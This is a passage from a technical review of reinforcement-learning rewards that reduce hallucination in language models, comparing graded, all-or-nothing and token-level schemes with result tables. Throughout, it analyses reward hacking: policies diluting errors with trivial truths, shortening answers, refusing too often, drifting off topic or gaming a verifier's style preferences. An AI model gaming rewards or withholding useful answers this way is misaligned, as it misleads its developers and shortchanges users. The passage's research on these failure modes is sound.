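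Adding a bonus for detail with a weight of 0.1 puts A ahead of B, so five more true claims now outweigh two errors. With a weight of 0.01, B stays ahead by 0.76 to 0.75, and the two answers tie at a weight of about 0.03.

The all-or-nothing reward makes every word of A less likely, including its eight true claims. It makes B, C and D more likely by the same amount, so it does not distinguish a short useful answer from a refusal or a lecture on immigration law. "I don't know" always gets the full reward because it makes no claim that the evidence could contradict. Only the KL penalty, which favors answers the starting model was already likely to write, affects the choice among the three.

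If all the answers in a group contain errors, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If 5% of the answers to a difficult prompt are free of errors, there is a 66% chance that every answer in a group of eight contains an error. A graded reward still separates bad answers from worse ones, but it may encourage the wrong behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a case in which developers rewarded a search agent for the overlap between its answers and the reference answers. This restored the training signal, but the agent began making needless tool calls and its performance collapsed.

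### When a doubtful claim is worth stating

The two rewards also differ in how they treat a claim that is only probably true. Suppose a policy can add one more claim to an answer, and the claim has probability $p$ of being supported. The expected change in precision is

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1} - \frac{S}{T} = \frac{p - S/T}{T+1}.$$

The claim therefore raises expected precision whenever $p$ is higher than the answer's current precision, so the standard for adding a claim gets stricter as the answer becomes more accurate. For example, a claim with a 50% chance of being true raises the expected precision of an answer that is 45% accurate, but even a claim with an 80% chance lowers it if the answer is already 90% accurate.

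A bonus for detail lowers the value of $p$ above which the reward favors adding a claim. For answer A, this threshold is 0.73 under the first graded reward in the table and about 0.65 with a bonus of $0.1\log(1+S)$.

An all-or-nothing reward favors leaving out any claim that might be false. If errors are independent, adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true multiplies the chance of an error-free answer by $p$. When each claim is 90% likely to be true, an answer with three claims has a 73% chance of earning the reward, one with ten has a 35% chance, and one with thirty has a 4% chance. The expected precision is 0.9 in all three cases.

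Verifier errors add to the pressure to write less under all-or-nothing scoring. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a perfect answer fails 6% of the time with three claims and 45% with thirty. A graded reward would lose about 0.02 on average for either answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore needs something else to keep answers from getting shorter, while graded scoring needs something to keep them on topic.

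### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a three-part reward after early versions of their policy had found ways to score well with poor answers. The reply about Leon Wildes that turned into a list of facts about immigration law was one of them. Their reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term adds $\mu$ if a judge considers the answer $y$ better than a reference model's answer to the same question. An answer that does not follow the required format, with the reasoning separate from the final reply, gets −1 instead. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before.

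During training, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that training had started from. It wrote its own answer to the question as a reference, then decided whether the policy's answer was better. This comparison is coarse, since an answer earns the whole bonus or none of it, but it can reflect things that no claim-by-claim check would capture. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge for the final evaluation, so the policy could not score well merely by exploiting quirks of Llama's judgement.

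They used groups of four answers and subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This matters for graded rewards. If four answers score between 0.70 and 0.72, dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages as large as those in a group with real differences in quality. Without the division, the update stays small.

The researchers then trained the same model with different parts of the reward. The figures are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

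| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
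| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded only for precision, the policy made more supported claims, although the researchers had expected this reward to shorten answers. Its win rate fell because it had added true statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail improved both factuality measures but made the answers worse, because the easiest way to state more facts without making more errors is to state general ones.

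Adding the relevance term lowered the policy's precision by 1.6 points but raised its win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The researchers chose this version as their main model, so their headline results come from a two-part reward without the detail bonus. Adding the small detail bonus produced 13% more supported claims, lowered precision by one point and kept the win rate above 50%. The larger bonus produced 88% more supported claims than the original model but brought back the irrelevant material.

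A relevance bonus of 0.1 is small enough that a badly off-topic answer can still win. If the judge approves of B and rejects D, B scores 0.85 with the bonus and D scores 0.92 without it. The bonus would have to exceed 0.17 to put B ahead. The smaller bonus probably worked in practice because most answers in a group differ less than B and D do, and because the policy drifts off topic gradually, so the bonus can discourage this before the answers become extreme.

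The win rate also varied between sets of questions. The main model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs about a specific topic, and 59.8% on biographies. On two of the other sets it was within two points of 50%. On the hardest set, FACTORY, it won only 47.1%, a small loss in usefulness, but its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. The researchers cite cost as the reason no people checked these results.

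Their offline DPO model had nearly the same precision but won far fewer comparisons. The researchers had selected its training pairs for precision and length but not for relevance, so the relevance term may explain much of the difference between the two methods.

### Diluting errors with trivial truths

A reward for precision can rise even if the policy corrects no errors. Adding ten obvious truths to answer A would raise its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 and leave both errors in place. In medicine, a list of correct but familiar advice could hide a wrong dose. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem, which they call dilution, in *Baichuan-M3*, their account of training a medical language model. They also warn of the opposite problem, in which a heavy penalty for errors makes the model too cautious to give a full answer.

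Their policy already had a task reward, $R_{\text{task}}$, between 0 and 1. To calculate it, a language model checks the answer against a list of weighted criteria for a good medical response. The factuality penalty is separate. The system groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true statement in different words earns nothing. It then gives each remaining claim $k$ a weight $w_k$ and calculates

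$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}(k\text{ is refuted or uncertain})}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The researchers intend this to make errors in the main statements count for more. It seems an imperfect measure of importance, because a trivial claim with its own sentence will closely resemble that sentence and get a high weight, while a wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence may get a lower one. Grouping similar claims removes paraphrases, but a policy could still dilute its errors by adding true claims about other things.

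To avoid excessive caution, Dou and colleagues make the penalty depend on how well the answer does the task. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right) R_{\text{fact}}.$$

An answer with a task reward of 0.75 receives less than 1% of the factuality penalty. At 0.85 it receives half, and at 0.95 it receives 99%. The policy can therefore learn to give good medical answers before errors reduce its reward much.

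Because of this gate, a better answer can get a lower reward. For example, if two answers have the same factuality penalty of −0.2 but task rewards of 0.80 and 0.95, their total rewards are about 0.78 and 0.75, so the policy gets more reward for the less complete answer. This can happen only if the weighted share of doubtful claims exceeds 8%, because below that level the penalty never grows faster than the task reward. Hallucination rates in the reported training runs were mostly under 8%, so the effect was probably small for this model, but it could be serious for a model that makes more errors.

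The researchers compared three rewards starting from the same model. With the task reward alone, the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but severely damaged answer quality. The gated version reduced the hallucination rate to about 3.5% and kept the score near 0.665. Because this version changed both the weighting of claims and the gate, we can't tell from this experiment which change was responsible.

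With factuality training, the evidence refuted 2.45% of the model's claims, compared with 4.68% without it. The share of claims the verifier could neither confirm nor refute fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The HealthBench score was 65.1, compared with 66.2 without the training. Classifiers applied to the model's internal states suggested that a larger share of the remaining errors matched what the model had learned, which is consistent with the idea that training led it to make fewer claims that were doubtful given what it had learned. However, the final test used a more thorough version of the verification system that had supplied the reward.

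Checking every claim with searches would have been too slow for online training. Different answers to the same medical question contain many of the same claims, so the system stores each verdict and reuses it for identical or very similar claims. Eventually it could reuse about 80% of verdicts. But it may treat two claims that differ only in a dose as similar enough to give them the same verdict.

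### What happened with an all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their method Binary RAR, for binary retrieval-augmented reward. They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on requests from real chatbot conversations, using groups of eight answers. The reward was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages.

They compared it with fine-tuning, DPO and two other online rewards: a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, and a graded reward based on VeriScore. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. Long answers are biographies and descriptions of people, places and other real subjects, and the figure is the average share of claims that are false. Short answers come from PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For these, the figure is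 the share of all questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval is a length-adjusted win rate on general requests, and the last column averages ten tests of other abilities, including AlpacaEval.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
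| Online, general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The general quality reward made long answers less factual, as rewards for other qualities had in earlier work. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. A policy trained on such ratings gets far more reward for adding detail than for correcting errors.

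Binary RAR had only a small advantage over VeriScore in long answers, almost all of it in biographies. There, Binary RAR reduced the share of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, while VeriScore reduced it to 51.7%. On the other set of long answers, the two were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. With Qwen3-4B, the overall gap was larger, with 37.7% for Binary RAR and 46.9% for VeriScore.

The larger difference is on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3-8B lost 12.5 points with VeriScore training and 0.8 with Binary RAR. Qwen3-4B again differed, losing 3.3 points with VeriScore and gaining 1.3 with Binary RAR. None of the factuality rewards changed mathematics or programming scores much. The main argument for Binary RAR is therefore its performance on short answers and the quality of its open-ended ones.

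The biographies became much shorter without losing many true claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while false ones fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Cutting claims at random would have left only about four correct ones. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and the win rate without the length adjustment stayed almost the same, going from 59.4 to 59.3.

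On short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know" when the prompt allowed it, doing so for 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, mostly because it got better at choosing which questions to answer. Wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points, while correct ones fell by only about 2. When the prompt required a guess, PopQA accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased the answers the policy withheld.

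### Does all-or-nothing scoring resist reward hacking?

The best argument for an all-or-nothing reward comes from the mathematics of the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If every error-free answer gets a reward of 1, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so error-free answers become more common but their frequencies relative to one another don't change. In the 2026 version of their paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues say this is why the method preserves a model's other abilities.

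Graded rewards lack this property. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for Qwen3-8B, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the relative probability of two answers at the optimum by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the verifier scored a certain style even slightly higher, style would dominate the choice between two accurate answers. Real training stops well short of the optimum but moves toward it.

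However, a policy can preserve the relative probabilities of error-free answers and still write shorter answers than before. Suppose a model writes thirty claims 90% of the time and three claims the other 10%, and each claim is independently 90% likely to be true. About 66% of its error-free answers are then short ones, so a policy that learned to give only error-free answers, in the same proportions as before, would give short answers 66% of the time instead of 10%. Its answers could also still contain invented details that the verifier had failed to contradict.

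Chen, Asai and colleagues found that all-or-nothing scoring did not by itself stop the policy from exploiting the reward. With the KL penalty set to 0.001, the policy gave short, uninformative answers that had few errors but scored lower on AlpacaEval. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run kept its AlpacaEval score at 0.001, so the strength needed seems to depend on the model.

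The comparison with VeriScore also changes several things at once. Qwen3-32B did the checking for both rewards, but in different ways.

| | Binary RAR | VeriScore baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 or 1 | Share of claims supported |
| What the verifier judges | Whole answer | One claim at a time |
| Claims the evidence does not settle | Accepted | Count against the answer |
| Evidence | Eight passages of up to 512 tokens per answer | Four passages of up to 256 tokens per claim |
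| Usual length of training | 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

The most important difference may be that the baseline has no reward for relevance, which the table does not show. The paper describes the baseline as a reward for supported claims and mentions no relevance term, although it cites Chen, Kulikov and colleagues as the source of the method. Their ablation had already shown that rewarding precision without relevance makes answers less useful, and that adding relevance reverses the loss. Given their results, a low AlpacaEval score is expected for this baseline and is not evidence that graded rewards fail when developers also reward relevance.

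The runs also differed in length, which complicates the comparison. The researchers planned to stop a run if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, and this rule ended VeriScore training early. Even so, the reported VeriScore model had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. It might have kept more of its usefulness at an earlier checkpoint or hallucinated less at a later one, so reporting both measures throughout training would allow a fairer comparison than a single checkpoint from each run.

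### Changing one thing at a time

Three further experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues help separate the causes. In one, they kept VeriScore but gave a reward of 1 if the score reached 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Answers still became less useful, so turning a score into a yes-or-no reward does not by itself prevent this. However, an answer could earn the full reward with errors in up to half its claims, so the experiment did not test the rule that a single error reduces the reward to 0.

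As described earlier, a graded reward that counted only contradicted claims as errors led to less relevant answers. So accepting claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts cannot by itself explain Binary RAR's advantage either.

The third experiment comes closest to testing all-or-nothing scoring. The same verifier read the whole answer and the same kind of evidence, but scored the answer from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly, which supports the argument that finer scores give a policy more to exploit. But the rating measured how confident the verifier was that the answer contained an error, not how much of the answer was true. Tone may affect that confidence more than it affects a count of false claims, so the result does not carry over to every graded reward.

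Another group's results point slightly the other way. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with a reward of 1 only if the evidence supported every claim. They compared this with a reward equal to the share of claims supported. The graded reward made individual claims marginally more accurate and had an even smaller advantage in the share of answers without errors. Both versions used the same verdicts, so this is a cleaner test of the scoring rule than the comparison with VeriScore. But it measured accuracy, not usefulness, so it doesn't show which reward is easier to hack.

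Without a KL penalty, training can make answers much shorter. This happened when Wang and colleagues left the penalty out, even though they subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little detail. On LongFact, the number of claims that Qwen3-4B made fell from 22.6 to 14.7, while the share that were true rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. The number of true claims therefore fell from about 20 to 14. Most of the claims the policy cut were true, as expected when about 90% were true before training.

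On biographies, only 28.7% of the model's claims were true before training. Training cut the average number of claims per response from 16.6 to 8.0, while the number of true claims rose from about 5 to 6. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore remove little correct detail when a model makes many errors, and more when it is already fairly accurate. Training also rewarded refusals on short questions, and the trained model refused about 30% of the biography requests, so the biographies it did write contained more claims than the average of 8.0 suggests.

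*Enhancing Reliability* also tested whether the reward should cover the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Checking every claim in the reasoning improved results when the model had a document to work from but worsened them on LongFact. Wang and colleagues suspect that the verifier counted guesses as false statements even when the model later corrected them. They settled on checking a short summary of the reasoning, which took less computation and gave more consistent results.

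*Only Say What You Know* restores the missing relevance term and compares the two approaches. It trains four models with Binary RAR and with a graded reward for precision, detail and relevance, then scores the results with F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
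| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, even though the measure resembles the graded reward and might have favored it. The measure does not account for relevance, so similar scores do not mean that people would find the answers equally useful. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of reward. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than 6 points with either reward, while Qwen3-8B, the model behind Binary RAR's best-known results, barely changed.

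## Rewards for single sentences, claims and words

A single reward, whether graded or all-or-nothing, raises or lowers the probability of every word in an answer together, although usually only a few words are wrong. In the financial answers that Li and colleagues examined, 2.77% of the tokens were hallucinated on average, but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one answer with a hallucination. Groups in which five or more answers contained hallucinations accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

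In an answer of 300 tokens, 2.77% is about eight. If the answer gets a negative advantage $A$, GRPO pushes all 300 tokens down with equal strength. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the update is proportional to

$$A\Big(\sum_{t\in\mathcal{H}} g_t+\sum_{t\in\mathcal{F}} g_t+\sum_{t\in\mathcal{N}} g_t\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hallucinated tokens, $\mathcal{F}$ the tokens of true claims, and $\mathcal{N}$ everything else. Only the sum over $\mathcal{H}$ corrects the error. The rest of the update partly cancels over many samples, but it adds noise and can teach the policy to write less.

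Wu and colleagues addressed this problem with human labels for parts of an answer, while Mask-DPO used automatic labels on fixed pairs of answers. FoRAG, RLFH, FSPO and BALTO also use automatic labels, but they train the policy on answers it generates during training. These four methods differ in how they convert a label into a reward and in which words receive that reward.

### FoRAG varies the judgement and the reward model

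The verifier and the reward model can work on units of different sizes. *FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested six combinations on long answers to questions that come with web passages. The verifier judged the whole answer, each sentence or each claim. The reward model, which learned to predict these verdicts, either scored each judged segment directly or scored every token and combined those scores into a segment score.

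For claims, the segment is still the sentence. Once a language model has rewritten a sentence as separate claims, it is no longer clear which words each claim came from, so the method combines the claim verdicts into a score for the sentence. If $v_{ij}$ is the verdict on claim $j$ of sentence $i$, the reward model's score $\hat R_i$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Big(\hat R_i-\text{Agg}_j(v_{ij})\Big)^2,$$

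where Agg is the average, minimum or maximum. The choice matters when a sentence contains one true claim and one false one: the average is 0.5, the minimum 0 and the maximum 1. For yes-or-no verdicts on answers or sentences, the loss is instead $-v_i\log\hat R_i-(1-v_i)\log(1-\hat R_i)$. A token-level reward model uses the same losses, with $\hat R_i=\text{Agg}_t(\hat r_t)$ computed from its token scores $\hat r_t$.

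PPO then adds each segment's score at the segment's last token, as in Wu and colleagues' method, and applies a KL penalty to every token. To reduce noise, the researchers subtract the score of an answer that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged consistent with the passages. Before this training, the policy, Llama 2 7B, scored 65.8% in Chinese and 79.8% in English.

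| Unit judged | Segment scores, Chinese | Segment scores, English | Token scores, Chinese | Token scores, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 75.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% | 83.8% |
| Sentence | 80.7% | 87.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% |
| Claim | 82.2% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 87.1% |

Judging sentences instead of whole answers improved consistency more than judging claims instead of sentences. With segment scores, the move to sentences made 20 more of the 398 Chinese answers and 8 more of the 272 English answers consistent. The move to claims added only 6 Chinese and 3 English answers, which could be due to chance. Coherence, helpfulness and length barely changed. The claim version took 67.7% more training time than standard RLHF in a simple implementation that scores sentences one after another.

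Token-level reward models did worse in every row. Cai and colleagues suspect that these models overfitted on long answers. The tokens had not been labeled individually, so the model had to infer from each sentence's label which tokens were responsible for it. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, make the related point that, for general preferences, a single token often means little in isolation and is hard even for people to label. The result from Cai and colleagues is therefore evidence against inferring token scores from coarser labels, but it does not show whether accurate token labels would help.

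GPT-4's judgements of whole answers are also uncertain. They matched human judgements in 77.0% of a sample of Chinese answers, and two rounds of human judgements matched each other in only 69.5%. Part of the gain restored consistency that the starting model had lost when it learned to plan an outline and write longer answers. This training had reduced the share of consistent answers from 80.9% to 65.8% in Chinese and from 87.5% to 79.8% in English.

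### RLFH rewards each claim where it ends

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) dropped the separate reward model. In its method, RLFH, the policy answers a question and then checks its own answer. It divides the answer into sentences, extracts the claims from each, and compares them with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels each claim correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong, where "vague" means that the passages are not enough to judge the claim. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 for useless or irrelevant to 5 for a direct answer to the question.

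The reward for truth is

$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\, f(\text{verdict})\,\lvert g(\text{rating})\rvert,$$

where $f$ and $g$ turn the labels into numbers and $\alpha=1$. For Qwen2.5-7B, $f$ is 0.45 for a correct claim, −1.0 for a vague one and −1.7 for a wrong one. The value of $g$ runs from 1.25 for a direct answer down to −0.2 for a useless statement. A mistake in the main point therefore costs more than a mistake in an aside, unlike in rewards that count all claims equally.

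A sentence with $N$ claims also earns

$$r_{\text{info}}=1.2\,\log\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\text{rating}_i)\big)\Big).$$

This term discourages refusals and very short answers, and the logarithm means that each additional claim in a sentence adds less reward than the one before. The total rewards for a sentence with one claim are as follows.

| Claim | Reward for truth | Reward for information | Total |
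|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question, correct | +0.56 | +0.97 | +1.54 |
| Answers the question, wrong | −2.13 | +0.97 | −1.15 |
| Irrelevant, correct | +0.09 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| Irrelevant, wrong | −0.34 | −0.27 | −0.61 |

True but irrelevant sentences lose reward, so the policy has no reason to pad its answers with them. However, a wrong answer to the question earns as much for information as a correct one. On the truth reward alone, the policy gains by stating an answer only if it is more than 79% likely to be true. With both rewards, the condition is

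$$1.54p-1.15(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or } p>0.43.$$

The bonus therefore makes it worthwhile to state an answer that is more likely wrong than right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used larger penalties and smaller rewards for truth, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 59%.

The method places the reward for truth by finding the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both a claim and its sentence. It adds the reward at the token where the matched text ends, and PPO passes some of the credit back to earlier tokens. This is more precise than placing the reward at the end of the sentence, but the reward still covers the whole claim, not just the word that makes it false.

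The researchers also trained versions that added the feedback at the end of each sentence or combined it into one value for the answer. They trained all versions on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Precision below is measured with FActScore and averaged over three test sets.

| Reward given for | Qwen: precision | Qwen: true claims per biography | Qwen: biographies answered | Llama: precision | Llama: true claims per biography | Llama: biographies answered |
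|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 20.9 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 20.2 | 65.4% | 64.7% | 15.9 | 87.9% |
| Each sentence | 65.5% | 19.7 | 63.7% | 66.9% | 17.1 | 92.3% |
| Each claim | 66.8% | 17.5 | 59.3% | 68.6% | 17.3 | 79.1% |

Precision rose with each step toward finer rewards in both models. With Qwen, finer rewards also led to fewer true claims and more refusals, so some of the gain came from saying less. The Llama results are stronger evidence for finer rewards. On HotpotQA questions, claim-level rewards increased true claims from 4.6 to 6.2 per answer and reduced false ones from 2.4 to 2.1. However, Llama also answered fewer biography requests after training with claim-level rewards.

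Wen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a policy judging its own answers might learn to approve its own mistakes. The retrieved passages limit this risk, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, did the final evaluation. When the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was the fixed judge throughout training, the policy reached the same average precision as when it judged itself.

### FSPO reverses the advantage of individual sentences

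Models that reason before answering can reach a correct answer through false statements, and a reward for the final answer alone reinforces those falsehoods. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization) for such models. A small verifier compares each sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning with supplied evidence and gives it a verdict $v_j$ of +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, including for remarks such as "Wait" that make no factual claim. The total reward is the average of the verdicts, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

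GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage $A_i$ for each answer. FSPO then adjusts it for every token in sentence $j$:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases} v_j\,\lvert A_i\rvert & \text{if } v_j=\pm1,\\ A_i & \text{if } v_j=0.\end{cases}$$

In an answer with an advantage of −0.58, a supported sentence gets +0.58 and a contradicted one keeps −0.58. In an answer with an advantage of +1.73, a contradicted sentence gets −1.73. Training therefore makes checked sentences more likely if they are supported and less likely if they are contradicted, regardless of the quality of the rest of the answer.

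In FSPO, the size of each sentence's reward or penalty still depends on the advantage of the whole answer. A false sentence in an answer with an advantage of 0.05 gets a penalty of only 0.05, while the same sentence in an unusually good or bad answer might get a penalty of 2. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, their advantages are all 0 and FSPO corrects nothing. Sentences with a verdict of 0 keep the answer's advantage, so an unsupported invention in a good answer still becomes more likely.

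Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematical problems and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the mathematics test MATH-500. The mathematical training probably explains much of the MATH-500 gain, so comparisons with other training methods are more useful. FSPO outperformed both ordinary GRPO on the same data and GRPO with the same combined reward but no change to the advantages. It did so on MATH-500 and on HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to choose the factual answer from two candidates. Choosing between answers is a different skill from writing one, so these results provide little evidence about long answers.

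### Averaging sentence scores or keeping them separate

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test of credit assignment. Its method, CorVer, trains models to answer factual questions from memory, using word counts instead of a verifier. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and an index is used to count how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is one to four, 0 if it is five to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. The policy also gets separate rewards for a correct final answer and for following the required format.

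The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with the full method and with parts removed. The figures are average accuracy over five question sets.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Rewards for the final answer and format only | 32.6% |
| Plus sentence scores, averaged over the answer | 35.5% |
| Plus sentence scores, each applied to its own sentence | 37.7% |

The sentence scores raised accuracy by 2.9 points even when the method averaged them over the whole answer. Applying each score to its own sentence added another 2.2 points, and accuracy improved on all five sets. This finer credit therefore accounts for a little under half of the total gain from the sentence scores, which is close to the share in Mask-DPO, where masking accounted for about a third.

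Fan and colleagues also rebuilt FoRAG, RLFH and FSPO for the same task and trained four models with each. FSPO improved average accuracy in all four. FoRAG and RLFH made three of the four less accurate than before training, in one case lowering accuracy from 40.7% to 33.6%. Neither method directly rewards a correct final answer, and FoRAG was designed for questions with supplied passages. The test also gives no credit for refusals. These results are stronger evidence that a reward can fail on a different task than that the original gains were not real.

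### BALTO balances penalties and rewards within an answer

BALTO (balanced token-level policy optimization) uses a verifier to check each claim against the supplied document. If a claim is false, the verifier copies out the shortest piece of text that makes it false. BALTO matches this text to tokens in the policy's output and counts those tokens as false and the rest of the claim as neutral. If the verifier cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as false. BALTO does not use a whole-answer reward or fixed values for true and false claims.

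Let $N^-$ be the number of false tokens in an answer and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims. If both are above zero, each token's advantage is

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the token is false,}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer has 2 false tokens, 10 true factual tokens and 20 neutral ones. Each false token gets −1 and each true one gets $2/10=+0.2$. The sum is

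$$2\times(-1)+10\times0.2+20\times0=0.$$

The answer as a whole is neither rewarded nor penalized, and the update shifts probability from its false words to its true ones. With only the penalty, the rewards would sum to −2, and the policy could avoid the penalty by writing fewer claims. With a fixed bonus of 1 for each true token, they would sum to +8, and the policy could increase its reward by adding safe claims.

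BALTO assigns an advantage of 0 to every token in an answer that has no errors or that says "I don't know". The model therefore learns only from answers that contain errors, and BALTO does not directly reward full accuracy or abstention. Balancing true tokens against false ones can also produce large bonuses. In an answer with 10 false tokens and 2 true ones, each true token gets +5, although such answers were rare in the financial data.

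Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect less noise from this rule. Under simplifying assumptions about how token gradients correlate, and with the labels held fixed, they prove that BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]<T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer. If exactly 2.77% of the tokens in every answer were false, the condition would hold only up to about 325 tokens. Longer answers might still benefit, but the proof does not cover them. In training on RAGTruth, one of the test datasets, the average size of BALTO's gradients was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for methods that reward whole answers. That alone is weak evidence of less noise, because BALTO gives most tokens an advantage of zero or close to it, and smaller advantages produce smaller gradients.

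### How BALTO compares with rewards for whole answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three datasets that pair each question with a document. All three measure faithfulness to the document. RAGTruth covers several kinds of documents and tasks, and FinLLM-Eval covers finance. In ConFiQA, the model must follow passages that contradict well-known facts, so a faithful answer can be false.

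The baselines were GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO with the share of supported claims as the reward, and an adapted version of FSPO. Every method used the same verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each cell below gives faithfulness, informativeness and their product as percentages. Faithfulness is the share of answers without any hallucination. Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question, so the untrained model scores 100%.

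| Model and dataset | Untrained | All-or-nothing GRPO | Graded GRPO | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| 8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| 8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
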